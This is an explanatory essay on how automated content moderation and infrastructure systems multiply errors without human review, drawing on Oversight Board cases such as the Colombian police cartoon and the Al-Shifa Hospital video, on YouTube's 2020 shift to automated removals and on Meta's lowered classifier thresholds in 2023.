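# How Errors Grow When Automated Systems Moderate Content or Run Critical Infrastructure Without Human Review

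## How one automated error becomes many

Social media platforms, cloud providers, power grids and robotaxi fleets all depend on systems that act without asking a person first. In content moderation, machines already make most of the decisions about which posts may stay on a platform, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a September 2024 paper by the Oversight Board. The Board is an independent body of human rights experts that reviews how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, applies its rules. "Automation amplifies human error", according to the paper, because biases in the training data and the system's design carry through into decisions made too fast for people to have much chance to step in.

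Harm amplification occurs when one error causes many harms because a system repeats it, passes it on or delays its correction. For example, a moderator who misreads a cartoon takes down one post. But if the platform adds the same mistaken decision to a matching bank, a database of digital fingerprints used to find and act on copies of images already judged, it removes every copy of the cartoon. This happened to a Colombian cartoon depicting police violence.

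### Learned models, fixed rules and ordinary automation

An automated system can turn one error into many without using artificial intelligence. The Oversight Board distinguishes rule-based tools, which flag posts containing certain words or block users who keep breaking the rules, from tools that use machine learning to judge by patterns. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), likewise counts decisions in government and business as automated when they come from predefined rules and ordinary program logic. One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian system that compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, which requires no machine learning. Between 2016 and 2019, it often issued debt notices based on mismatches without adequate checking. Some automation is simpler still and makes no judgments,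 such as a script that copies a settings file to every server a company owns.

A classifier is a learned model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as content that breaks a rule. If the score is above a set confidence threshold, the system acts without human review. One such classifier, trained to spot nudity, removed an Instagram picture that showed the symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's rules allowed nudity for medical purposes, but the system failed to detect the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top of the image. After the Oversight Board objected, Meta improved how its software reads text in images. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send to human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. Handing a decision to a person is called deferral, and it has to be built in. The EDPS points out that a system can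 register high uncertainty and still act if it has no mechanism for deferring.

The kind of system matters most when someone looks for the fault. An engineer can read a bad rule and work out every case it will affect. A classifier has no faulty line to read, and its mistakes may be visible only as a pattern across thousands of decisions.

### Where a person can step in

Human review is a person's examination of a machine's decision, either before or after it takes effect. The usual terms, human "in" or "on" the loop, are muddled, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces them with a causal test. If nothing happens until a person approves, that person is a gate. If the system acts by default and a person can intervene, the person is a switch. A compulsory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine, while a countdown during which an operator can veto the action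 is a switch. The two work similarly when the reviewer is attentive, but when the reviewer is asleep or overloaded, a gate halts the work and a switch lets every error through.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, calls human approval of each decision the strongest but slowest form of oversight and says that it decays into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have grounds to doubt it, also weakens this check. Supervising a system while it runs avoids the delay but relies on vigilance, which also declines. For an AI agent that takes many steps over a long task, the survey regards approval of every action as inherently impossible, and supervisors then need some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

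Review after a decision takes two forms, sampling and appeals. Staff can check a sample of past decisions, which scales well, but any harm has already happened by then, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error. Baum and Laux describe such checks as correcting the system's future behaviour while leaving the original decision in place. An appeal can change the original decision, but only if the person affected notices it and objects. A sudden rise in the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, is also a warning. If software decides the appeal too, there is no human review at any stage.

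Sometimes people cannot intervene in time. Automatic emergency braking in a car acts too quickly for anyone to correct it, but people can set its sensitivity and trigger distance beforehand and revise them with experience. Baum and Laux count this as a form of human control too, since people set limits on what the system may do rather than controlling each action.

### What makes an error grow

Automated systems can repeat an error much faster than people can. A typical commercial moderator reviews hundreds of items a day, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), so one who misunderstands a rule can misapply it a few hundred times in a day. The South African outlet IT-Online reported that TikTok's automated detection removed 178 million of the 184 million videos taken down worldwide in the first three months of 2026. That averages about 82,000 automated removals an hour.

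Even a slow process does wide damage if every machine has the same faulty file. The standard defence is a staged release, in which engineers apply a change to a small part of a system and extend it further only if nothing goes wrong. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), a reliability guide by a Google engineer, recommends spreading releases over hours, days or weeks so that engineers notice a fault before it reaches all users.

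The number of errors also depends on how long the fault takes to detect. Sachto divides an outage into time to detect and time to repair, and many small delays can lengthen the first. If an alert depends on log data that arrive five minutes late, every outage it covers lasts five minutes longer. Detection is harder in moderation than in computing, because a server that stops answering produces complaints within minutes, whereas a wrongly removed post looks the same on the company's dashboard as a rightly removed one. A circuit breaker, which halts automated action when a warning measure passes a set level, can act before a person notices the problem, but only if somebody has chosen a measure that changes when things go wrong.

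Errors also spread to whatever depends on the system. On Meta's platforms, a removal can bring a strike against the account, and enough strikes lead to restrictions or a ban. The Oversight Board warned that automation works so quickly that violations can pile up and disable an account. *Uses of Automated Systems*, a handbook chapter from the TSPA, the professional association for platform safety staff, describes platforms using automated systems to train other automated systems. The chapter lists this as a benefit, and it often is, but wrong labels can also pass from one system to the next. In infrastructure, much depends on the safe default, the state a system falls back to when its automation fails, because every dependent system has to operate under that state until the repair.

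Some automated errors are much harder to undo than others. A platform can restore a post in seconds, but it cannot restore the audience the post would have had that week. Police can release a suspect whom software wrongly identified, but they cannot undo the arrest. Some losses are also hard to count. In a 2026 review of automated moderation, the digital rights group EFF cites a Human Rights Watch warning that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes has been lost through the deletion of conflict footage.

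### A rough measure of the harm

Most of these factors fit into one approximation:

**harm = actions per hour × share wrong × harm per wrong action × hours until stopped, plus whatever cannot be undone**

A system that performs 10,000 actions an hour and gets 2% of them wrong will take 200 wrong actions if someone stops it after an hour, and 144,000 if it runs continuously for 30 days. Halving the error rate would halve that total, while catching the fault after one day instead of thirty would divide it by thirty, which is a good argument for spending on detection.

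The 2% is plausible. The trade outlet Global Dating Insights, citing one of TikTok's transparency reports under EU law, reported that later checks found 97.6% of the company's automated decisions correct. If the remaining 2.4% error rate also applied to TikTok's automated removals worldwide, nearly 2,000 removals would have been wrong in a typical hour in early 2026.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) uses a similar calculation to estimate how many posts the company removes by mistake. (A false positive is an action taken against something that broke no rule or posed no danger.) For each policy, Meta multiplies the number of removals by the share that were wrong, then adds up the results. It calculates each policy separately because Facebook makes hundreds of millions of spam removals a quarter but fewer than ten million for violence and incitement, so a single average would mostly describe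 spam. The total doesn't measure how much harm each mistake causes, so a wrongly deleted advertisement counts the same as a wrongly deleted report from a war zone.

The approximation assumes a steady rate and equal harm from each mistake. The second assumption fails under a strike system, where a fifth wrong removal may lead to the loss of the whole account. "Hours until stopped" also suits a fault with a beginning and an end better than the background errors that every moderation system makes all year. Both kinds of error appear in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The company's mistake rate held steady through the last quarter of 2025, except that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives "during a very brief period". Meta did not give the length of that period or the number of posts affected, so outsiders cannot work out the harm.

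### Rare violations and common mistakes

The share of wrong actions depends on both how good the classifier is and how rare its target is. Suppose a platform carries one billion posts, of which one in a thousand breaks a rule. Its classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other posts, and the platform removes every flagged post.

| | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 posts that break the rule | 900,000 | 100,000 |
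| 999,000,000 posts that do not | 999,000 | 998,001,000 |

More than half of the removals are wrong, although the classifier judges 99.9% of harmless posts correctly, because there are so many harmless posts that the few it misjudges outnumber the violations it catches. If the same classifier scans a million posts of which one in ten breaks the rule, it makes 90,000 correct removals and 900 wrong ones. This is why it matters so much whether a system scans everybody or a narrower group, as the Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* argues about proposals to scan private messages. The article adds that better models, higher thresholds and more review all reduce the problem. A higher threshold also causes the platform to miss more real violations.

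One in a thousand is a realistic order of magnitude for a single rule. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. About 91% of Meta's removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram are correct, a far higher share than in the example. For 90% of the example's removals to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless post in 10,000. But Meta's accuracy figures combine all its policies, including spam, and count removals by human reviewers, so they are weak evidence of how accurate a classifier working alone would be on a rare and difficult category.

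The same moderation record can look careless or excellent depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that fewer than one in a thousand of all posts were removed by mistake. Facebook and Instagram carried hundreds of billions of posts that quarter. One in a thousand of a hundred billion is a hundred million, so even a rate well below that ceiling could leave many people with a legitimate complaint.

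### Correlated error

Two systems that make mistakes independently offer some protection, because one may catch what the other misses. Errors are correlated when systems share a model, a rule or a file that causes them all to make the same mistake at once. If a hundred sites each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and they fail independently, about one is down on an average day and the other ninety-nine can cover for it. If they all run from one shared file that is bad one day in a hundred, they all work for months and then fail on the same day. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so the approximation above, which uses only averages, can't be used to distinguish them.

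Using AI models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. The second finding is worrying because companies will probably buy the more accurate models.

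Taking a majority vote among models does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Using a second model to check the first has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given.

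When automated systems make similar mistakes, a person rejected by one can be rejected by all of them. In a simulated job market by the same researchers, twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from a pool, around 20% got none. Not all of that gap is error, since even perfect judges would agree about the weakest applicants.

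Researchers disagree about how harmful shared algorithms are overall. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal argument against them to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cautions against condemning shared algorithms by a quick analogy with single-crop farming, and finds the objection that a single algorithm makes poorer use of information stronger. Shared systems also have a practical advantage, since a single correction repairs every copy once someone finds the fault.

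### The case for automation

Platforms most often defend automation by pointing to the volume of content. A moderator who reviewed 500 posts a day would need two million working days to read a billion. The Oversight Board criticises automated moderation but accepts that it is essential for finding harmful content at this scale and that it works for a large portion of moderation. Software is also consistent, whereas two moderators may rule differently on identical posts. The TSPA adds that automated systems can outperform people at some tasks, such as spotting networks of fake accounts, which requires analysing more behavioural data than anyone could read.

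Speed matters most when the harm is severe. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million re-uploads of the video within days, and its systems blocked 1.2 million of them at the moment of upload. Human reviewers could not have worked that fast. Users still made more than 800 edited versions, and small changes such as an added watermark made it harder for YouTube's software to recognise the footage. Even so, slower removal would have meant more people watching the killings.

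Automation can also spare moderators from harsh working conditions. Blackwell describes low-paid workers who must decide in seconds, meet unrealistic performance standards, and constantly view objectionable material. The EFF calls relief from this work the primary benefit of automated moderation, but notes that the people who label training data face much the same conditions.

*Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, an essay in *Big Data & Society*, questions whether platforms should automate moderation even if they could do it well. Platforms could instead use machines to flag posts and people to review them. In the example of a billion posts, the classifier flags about 1.9 million. If each reviewer read 500 a day, checking them all would take about 3,800 working days of reviewer time, which a large company could staff. Volume is therefore a strong reason to automate the search,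 but a weaker reason to let machines act on everything they find without human review.

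## One wrong database entry: the Colombian police cartoon

A matching bank saves a lot of work when the human decision behind an entry is right. In September 2022 the Oversight Board ruled on a case where the human decision was wrong and Meta's software kept acting on it after its own reviewers had contradicted it 210 times.

### From one verdict to every copy

First, a human reviewer proposes adding an image that seems to break a rule to a bank. For banks that enforce Meta's rules on dangerous individuals and organisations, two reviewers must then agree before the image can be added, a check called Dynamic Multi-Review. Software then turns the image into a hash, a string of data that serves as its fingerprint, and stores the hash in a bank for the relevant policy or part of it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes this procedure, based on Meta's answers to the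 Board's questions.

After that, no person has to do anything. The software computes a hash for each picture it scans and compares that hash with those in the bank. Depending on how Meta has set up the bank, the software can respond to a match by deleting the post, covering it with a warning screen or leaving it alone because reviewers have already cleared the picture. Meta can limit a bank to new uploads or run it on existing posts, so a new entry can also lead the software to remove pictures people posted years earlier.

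The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group that sent the Board a comment on the case, thought Meta was probably using perceptual hashing. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so a copy with a watermark or a slight rotation still matches, though one with text pasted across it may not. An ordinary hash, by contrast, changes completely if a single pixel changes.

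This is ordinary automation rather than a learned model. The software checks whether a picture resembles one in the bank, not whether it breaks a rule, and it does not use any text the user posted with it. Leaving out context makes little difference for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to share in almost any context, but it matters a lot for a photograph of a massacre, which a terrorist group may post as propaganda and a journalist as news. The Colombian cartoon was a simpler case because it broke no rule in any context and should never have been added to the bank.

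### Sixteen months, then a match

In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted the cartoon as a comment under someone else's post. The cartoon imitated the national police crest. Three uniformed figures with raised batons appeared to be kicking a fourth figure, who lay bleeding on the ground beside a book and a pencil. The text included "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

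The comment stayed up for 16 months. In January 2022 Meta's software matched it with an image in a bank for criminal organisations and removed it. By then the comment had three views and no user reports. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal on a different ground, that the cartoon broke its rules on violence and incitement. Meta looked at the case again only after the Board selected it. It then found that both decisions were wrong and restored the comment, about a month after taking it down.

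Other users had posted the same picture and had it removed in the same way. Users appealed 215 of these removals, and reviewers granted 210 of the appeals, or 98%. The user whose case reached the Board was presumably among the five whose appeals failed.

Meta's systems send an alert when a bank contains something the company considers viral, or when users win many appeals over a banked item. Both alerts were active for this bank, and the removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time the comment came down. A month later, nobody had reviewed the entry. The Oversight Board found it unclear whether the engineers had told the teams responsible for judging the content, and Meta did not say when it would have dealt with the alert. Nearly all the avoidable delay therefore came after the alert was sent.

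The public doesn't know how many posts were wrongly removed. The Board went through a lengthy process with Meta to verify the total, but Meta then barred it from publishing the figure, saying that it did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The Board could say only that the number was significant, even for a company of Meta's size. The total can't be estimated from the 215 appeals without knowing what share of users appealed. It would be 2,150 if one in ten did, and 21,500 if one in a hundred did.

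### One entry against a thousand judgements

Suppose users have posted 1,000 copies of a harmless cartoon. If a different reviewer judged each copy, and reviewers wrongly removed harmless posts 5% of the time, they would remove about 50 copies. One wrong bank entry would remove all 1,000, and every later copy uploaded while the entry remained.

This describes what happened in Colombia fairly well, but it is a slightly unfair way to compare the two methods because most bank entries are not mistakes. If reviewers with the same 5% error rate considered many harmless cartoons for banking, each with 1,000 copies, they would bank only about 5% of the cartoons. The table shows the results, assuming reviewers make their mistakes independently.

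| Who decides | Chance that all 1,000 copies go | Average wrong removals per cartoon |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reviewer for each copy | practically zero | 50 |
| One reviewer, whose verdict goes into the bank | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 1 in 400 | 2.5 |
| Three reviewers who must agree | 1 in 8,000 | 0.125 |

On these assumptions, a bank with a two-person check produces far fewer wrong removals than separate review. I would not rely on the exact figures, though, because they optimistically assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers learn the same rules from the same training material, and a picture that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the next. If the second reviewer repeated half of the first one's mistakes, the chance of a wrong entry would be 1 in 40 and the average number of wrong removals would rise to 25. Meta attributed the cartoon's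 entry to a human reviewer's mistake, and the Board did not explain in its decision how the mistake got past a second person.

A wrong bank entry removes the cartoon itself, along with its author's comment on the police, whereas 50 mistakes under separate review would remove 50 people's posts and leave the cartoon circulating. For this reason, the Board considered the stakes especially high when the banked item is political speech criticising the state. Concentrating the errors also makes the mistake easier to notice, because a 98% overturn rate on a single picture stands out far more than 50 scattered errors. However, Meta did not benefit from this until someone deleted the entry.

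### Why 210 successful appeals changed so little

When a reviewer upheld an appeal, Meta restored only that post and left the hash in the bank. The system then removed the cartoon when the next person uploaded it. That person had to file a new appeal, and another reviewer had to spend time reaching the same conclusion. People who did not appeal got their posts back only after the Board took up the case, when Meta reversed all the remaining removals and the related strikes and account restrictions.

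To correct the error at its source, someone had to update the bank after a successful appeal. At Meta, staff did this manually, if at all. Meta (2023) reported in May 2023 that staff in some policy areas checked successful appeals for groups of matching images that reviewers might have banked by mistake. The company hoped to automate this step that year to shorten the delay between a successful appeal and the removal of the images from the bank.

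A user who loses a single comment cannot know that hundreds of other people have had the same picture removed, or that a database entry is responsible. The Center for Democracy & Technology therefore proposed that Meta tell users when a database match has caused a removal and let them appeal against the entry as well as the removal. It also wanted moderators to be able to challenge an entry. Under either proposal, the first successful challenge to the entry could have stopped further removals.

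The group went further and argued that software should remove matches automatically only when the content breaks the rules in every context, with a person checking the rest. This would probably have saved most copies of the cartoon, since reviewers nearly always cleared it on appeal. But banks would then save much less labour, because someone would have to look at each of those matches. The group also worried that moderators who know a post matches a banked item may be more likely to decide that it breaks the rules. Meta confirmed that its banks can give guidance to reviewers, although the 98% success rate of appeals suggests that any influence was weak in this case.

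Matching can also fail because of software bugs. In the first quarter of 2022, Meta restored more than 413,000 pieces of content after a bug in its matching technology, according to company figures that the Center cites. A bug can produce false matches even if every entry in the bank is correct, so engineers have to repair the software rather than remove entries.

### Reassessing what users successfully appeal

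The Board made three non-binding recommendations. One was to reassess any banked item that draws many appeals, a high share of which succeed. Meta agreed in part. It explains in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, that no single team runs all the banks, so each team would have to adopt the necessary tools at its own pace.

The most important of these tools is an "appeals circuit breaker". When a small number of appeals over a group of matching images succeed, and the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is "reasonable", the tool pauses action on the group and people review the images again. Meta published no numbers for either condition. The cartoon had 42 successful appeals for every unsuccessful one, so almost any setting would have triggered the pause.

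How much harm that would have prevented depends on when the removals happened. If users were uploading the cartoon over several weeks, a breaker that tripped at the tenth successful appeal would have prevented most of the later removals. If the software had removed most copies in one sweep through old posts, the breaker would have tripped too late, and Meta would still have had to restore them in bulk. The breaker also relies on people appealing, and they may not bother to appeal the removal of an old comment that few people saw.

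When reviewers clear an image, Meta can move it to an "ignore" bank, so that one correct decision protects later copies from removal. A mistaken entry would likewise protect every copy of something harmful. Meta was also building a tool to distinguish technical faults from reviewers' mistakes, and testing a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find patterns behind false positives.

By May 2023 some policy areas required at least three reviewers to agree before an item entered a bank, and Meta was periodically removing poor or misclassified entries. In November 2023 Meta declared the recommendation complete, after setting up a working group to standardise how its teams manage banks. But the Board had asked Meta to tell it what rates of appeal and successful appeal trigger a review, and to confirm publicly that such reviews cover every bank of violating content. Meta gave no rates in its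 November update, and promised standard rules for reassessment only "where applicable". Meta's use of "complete" can also mean that it has finished carrying out part of a recommendation.

The same update describes a classifier that takes human input and predicts matches across several kinds of violation. The matching system has therefore gained a learned component since the cartoon case, so anyone investigating a future error may have to examine both the bank entry and the classifier's predictions.

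### The error rates Meta will not publish

The Board also asked Meta to publish how often it banks content by mistake under each policy. When the Board investigated, Meta mostly audited banks one at a time. It was working on a unified measure of how accurate matching was across a whole policy, but did not have one yet. The Board argued that without such a measure, nobody could tell whether matching suited some policies better than others.

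Meta refused, arguing that matching is one part of a larger system and a later step may resolve an earlier error, so figures for individual banks could confuse readers. The objection has some merit, since a wrong match harms nobody if a reviewer catches it before the post comes down. But it applies to errors counted at the moment of matching, and Meta could instead count the posts that stayed down after every later step. In the cartoon's case, those steps included a failed appeal and an alert that led to no review.

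In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta said it was compiling indicators of accuracy across various policies to share confidentially with the Board. In 2025 it began publishing a worldwide mistake rate, but this does not separate one policy or bank from another. Meta estimates wrongful removals policy by policy, so it evidently has the kind of figures the Board wanted for removals in general, though perhaps not for banks.

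The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed to a more open example. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs a hash database shared by its member companies, including Meta. The forum discloses what kinds of content qualify and how much the database holds, which in 2021 was 2.3 million hashes of 320,000 images and videos. Openness matters even more for a shared database because one wrong entry can cause removals at several companies at once.

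### A deadline for review

The Board's remaining recommendation concerned the month in which the alert led to no action. It asked Meta to limit the time between flagging a banked item for review and removing it from the bank if it proves harmless. Meta replied that many teams already had strict standards, but these would have to differ from bank to bank. In some established banks, staff pulled out heavily appealed items for possible review within 48 hours. That deadline covers starting a review, not finishing one, but it would still have been a great improvement on the month of inaction over the cartoon.

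In November 2023 Meta moved this recommendation to its long-term list. The report for the second half of 2024 described a more substantial change. Meta had built a system to detect spikes in which a banked item matches a large volume of apparently harmless posts. The system then pauses all action on the item until staff review it, which they are expected to do within 36 hours. If they find the item harmless, they remove it from the bank.

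The report for the second half of 2025, published in March 2026, adds a stronger rule. Meta says that if staff miss the deadline, enforcement against the item stops permanently. Posts now stay up when an alert goes unanswered, whereas in 2022 the software kept removing the cartoon. Meta marked the recommendation complete and gave the Board the detailed guidance in confidence. The Board had also asked for a year of data on how well Meta was meeting its deadline, but the public update doesn't mention any.

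*H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) describes how Meta, after consulting the Board, also invested further in Dynamic Multi-Review to prevent mistakes at the outset. The investment was meant to extend cross-check, a programme that gives some posts additional review, so its effect on banks is uncertain.

Unlike the appeals circuit breaker, the spike detector can act before any user has complained. But an image that only a few people share each week might never trigger it, and a real atrocity video could, because it also produces a sudden flood of matches. A 36-hour pause after the Christchurch attack would have let through many of the copies that Facebook blocked at upload. Meta's public description makes no exception for such footage, though the confidential guidance may.

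## Fewer human checks in an emergency: YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2023

In March 2020, YouTube knowingly accepted more wrongful removals because the pandemic had sent many of its reviewers home and it considered missed violations worse than wrongful removals. Meta made a similar choice in October 2023, when it lowered the confidence thresholds of its classifiers after the Hamas attack on Israel. Both companies let learned models act without human review more often, so their records from before and after provide some evidence of how many mistakes people had been catching.

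### YouTube sends its reviewers home

YouTube's software normally flags videos that may break the rules and sends them to human reviewers, who act as a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. In March 2020, YouTube announced that automated systems would start removing some videos without human review.

YouTube explained the decision that August in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). The company said it could have limited the software to what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. Instead, it let the software remove more on its own, knowing that some harmless videos would be removed too. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, where the extra removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

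The table shows YouTube's transparency figures, as reported in Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020), Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and MyJoyOnline, and overturn rates calculated from those figures.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% |
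| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | about 161,000 | 49% |

Removals rose by 87% between the first and second quarters of 2020, slightly less than the "more than double" that YouTube's own post reported. The rise was steepest in the areas where YouTube had sacrificed the most accuracy. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Software first detected 95% of the removed videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), but that figure includes videos that a person later reviewed.

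### How many of the removals were wrong

Creators appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and half of those appeals succeeded. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, or 1.4% of the quarter's removals, which is roughly the lowest the error rate could have been. If the other removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube would have wrongly removed about 5.6 million videos. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because people who think they broke no rule are more likely to appeal than people who post spam.

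In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers look at millions of videos that its software has flagged and find that they break no rule. When many of those reviewers were absent, removals rose by 5.3 million. Some of the increase was probably videos that reviewers would have cleared, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

YouTube also tried to limit the harm from each mistake. It issued no strike for a video removed without human review unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules, so creators were less likely to lose their channels after a run of bad removals. It also put extra staff on appeals, but many creators never appealed, and their videos stayed down.

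### What else changed in 2020

The first quarter of 2020 was a low starting point. In April to June 2019, with reviewers working as usual, YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). The increase from that quarter was only 27%. The pandemic also changed what people uploaded and watched. EFF describes a dramatic rise in social media use and a surge of misinformation, either of which could have raised removals even with a full staff.

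The appeal figures also have problems. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 the company stopped including appeals against other penalties, such as age restrictions, in its count of removal appeals. Google also corrected the reinstatement figures for late 2019, which had included some videos by mistake. Engadget published its figures before these corrections, so the first row of the table is less reliable than the other two. Creators have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals fall in the quarter after the removal.

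The overturn rate more likely doubled because YouTube's removals became less accurate. None of these other factors easily explains the increase. More uploads would lead to more removals and more appeals, but there is no obvious reason why a larger share of appeals would succeed. The figures can't separate the effect of having fewer reviewers from the effect of removing videos more readily, because YouTube made both changes at once.

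By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the software could find videos that might be harmful but was often not as good at deciding which to remove, especially for hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment (interview reposted in Low, 2020, *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation*). For a more recent quarter, Google's *Transparency Report* lists 369,398 appeals and 46,372 reinstatements, an overturn rate of about 13%. The return of human review could have lowered the rate, but so could better software or different rules.

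### Meta lowers its thresholds after 7 October

The attack on 7 October 2023 and Israel's military response led to a surge of violent material on Facebook and Instagram. Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content in the first three days (UPI, 2023). It also lowered the confidence thresholds at which its classifiers removed posts for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. According to the Oversight Board, the change covered content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. Meta told the Board that it was putting safety first, and the Board noted that the change helped where there were too few human reviewers.

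The figures reported in the press are for a related measure, hiding comments. Senator Warren's office quoted them from the Wall Street Journal in a December 2023 letter to Meta. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only if its system gave an 80% probability that the comment broke the rules. After the attack, Meta cut that threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and soon afterwards to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. Meta explained the change by saying that more comments from the territories were breaking its rules, according to Ynet's *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*.

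Some employees objected. One wrote on an internal forum that what Meta was saying and what it was doing seemed "completely opposed", according to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and colleagues, 2023). The article also reported that Meta's tools struggled with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic and in some cases had too little Hebrew data to work well. Meta had therefore just decided to act on lower scores in the places where its scores were least reliable.

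### What a lower threshold does

Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate, so that a quarter of the comments it scores at 25% break the rules. The table shows what happens to comments scored exactly at each reported threshold.

| Threshold | Harmless comments hidden, per 100 at that score | Harmless comments hidden for each violation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 60 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 75 | 3 |

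When a platform lowers its threshold for removal, it also removes every item that scores between the new threshold and the old one. If those items have on average a 40% chance of breaking a rule, about 60 of every 100 extra removals are wrong.

The overall error rate rises more slowly, because the system still makes its safer removals. Suppose it used to make 1,000 removals a day, 950 of them right and 50 wrong. The lower threshold adds another 1,000, of which 400 are right and 600 wrong. The system now makes 1,350 correct removals a day, 42% more than before, and 650 wrong ones, thirteen times as many. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a violation than to remove a harmless post.

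These figures are arguably too harsh on Meta. The chance that a comment with a given score breaks the rules depends partly on how common violations are, as in the earlier example of a billion posts. If calls for violence become four times as common relative to harmless comments, and each kind of comment looks the same as before, a comment with a score of 25% has about a 57% chance of breaking the rules. A classifier tuned in quieter times would therefore give scores that are too low, and lowering the threshold would partly correct for that.

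But war also changes what harmless posts look like. People share far more footage of the dead and injured to document what is happening, and much of it resembles the footage that a graphic-violence classifier learned to remove. If those posts increase as fast as real violations, a post with a given score is no more likely to be a violation than before, and the lower threshold mainly removes people's evidence. Meta could have found out whether this was happening by having people check a random sample of posts that scored between the old and new thresholds.

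### The Al-Shifa Hospital video

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike at or near Gaza City's Al-Shifa Hospital. It showed people, including children, lying injured or lifeless on the ground. The caption blamed the Israeli army and tagged human rights and news organisations. Meta's software removed the video under its rules on graphic violence. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal because the classifiers gave "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. No person looked at the video at either stage, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023).

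Meta reviewed the video again after the Board selected the case. The relevant rule banned videos showing internal organs, and Meta could not tell for certain whether this one did. It decided that even if organs were visible, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen, because the user had posted it to raise awareness.

A more accurate classifier might not have prevented this mistake. The Board found that Meta's automated systems did not seem able to treat a caption condemning the violence as a reason to put a warning screen on a graphic video instead of removing it. It was also unclear whether the classifiers could pass such a video to a human reviewer. Even a classifier that spotted internal organs perfectly would have removed some videos that Meta wanted to keep.

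The lower threshold is less clearly to blame. The Board said only that it may have made matters worse, and the video scored so high at the appeal that the software might have removed it under the old threshold too. The automatic appeal was the bigger failure, because an appeal is supposed to provide a second opinion and this one relied on a classifier score again.

Automatic appeals also make the overturn rate a less reliable warning of errors. YouTube's rate jumped to 49% because people decided the appeals and disagreed with the software. If software rejects the appeals with the highest confidence scores, the rate stays low even when those scores are wrong. A circuit breaker that relies on successful appeals, like the one Meta was developing for its matching banks, would then have few of them to detect.

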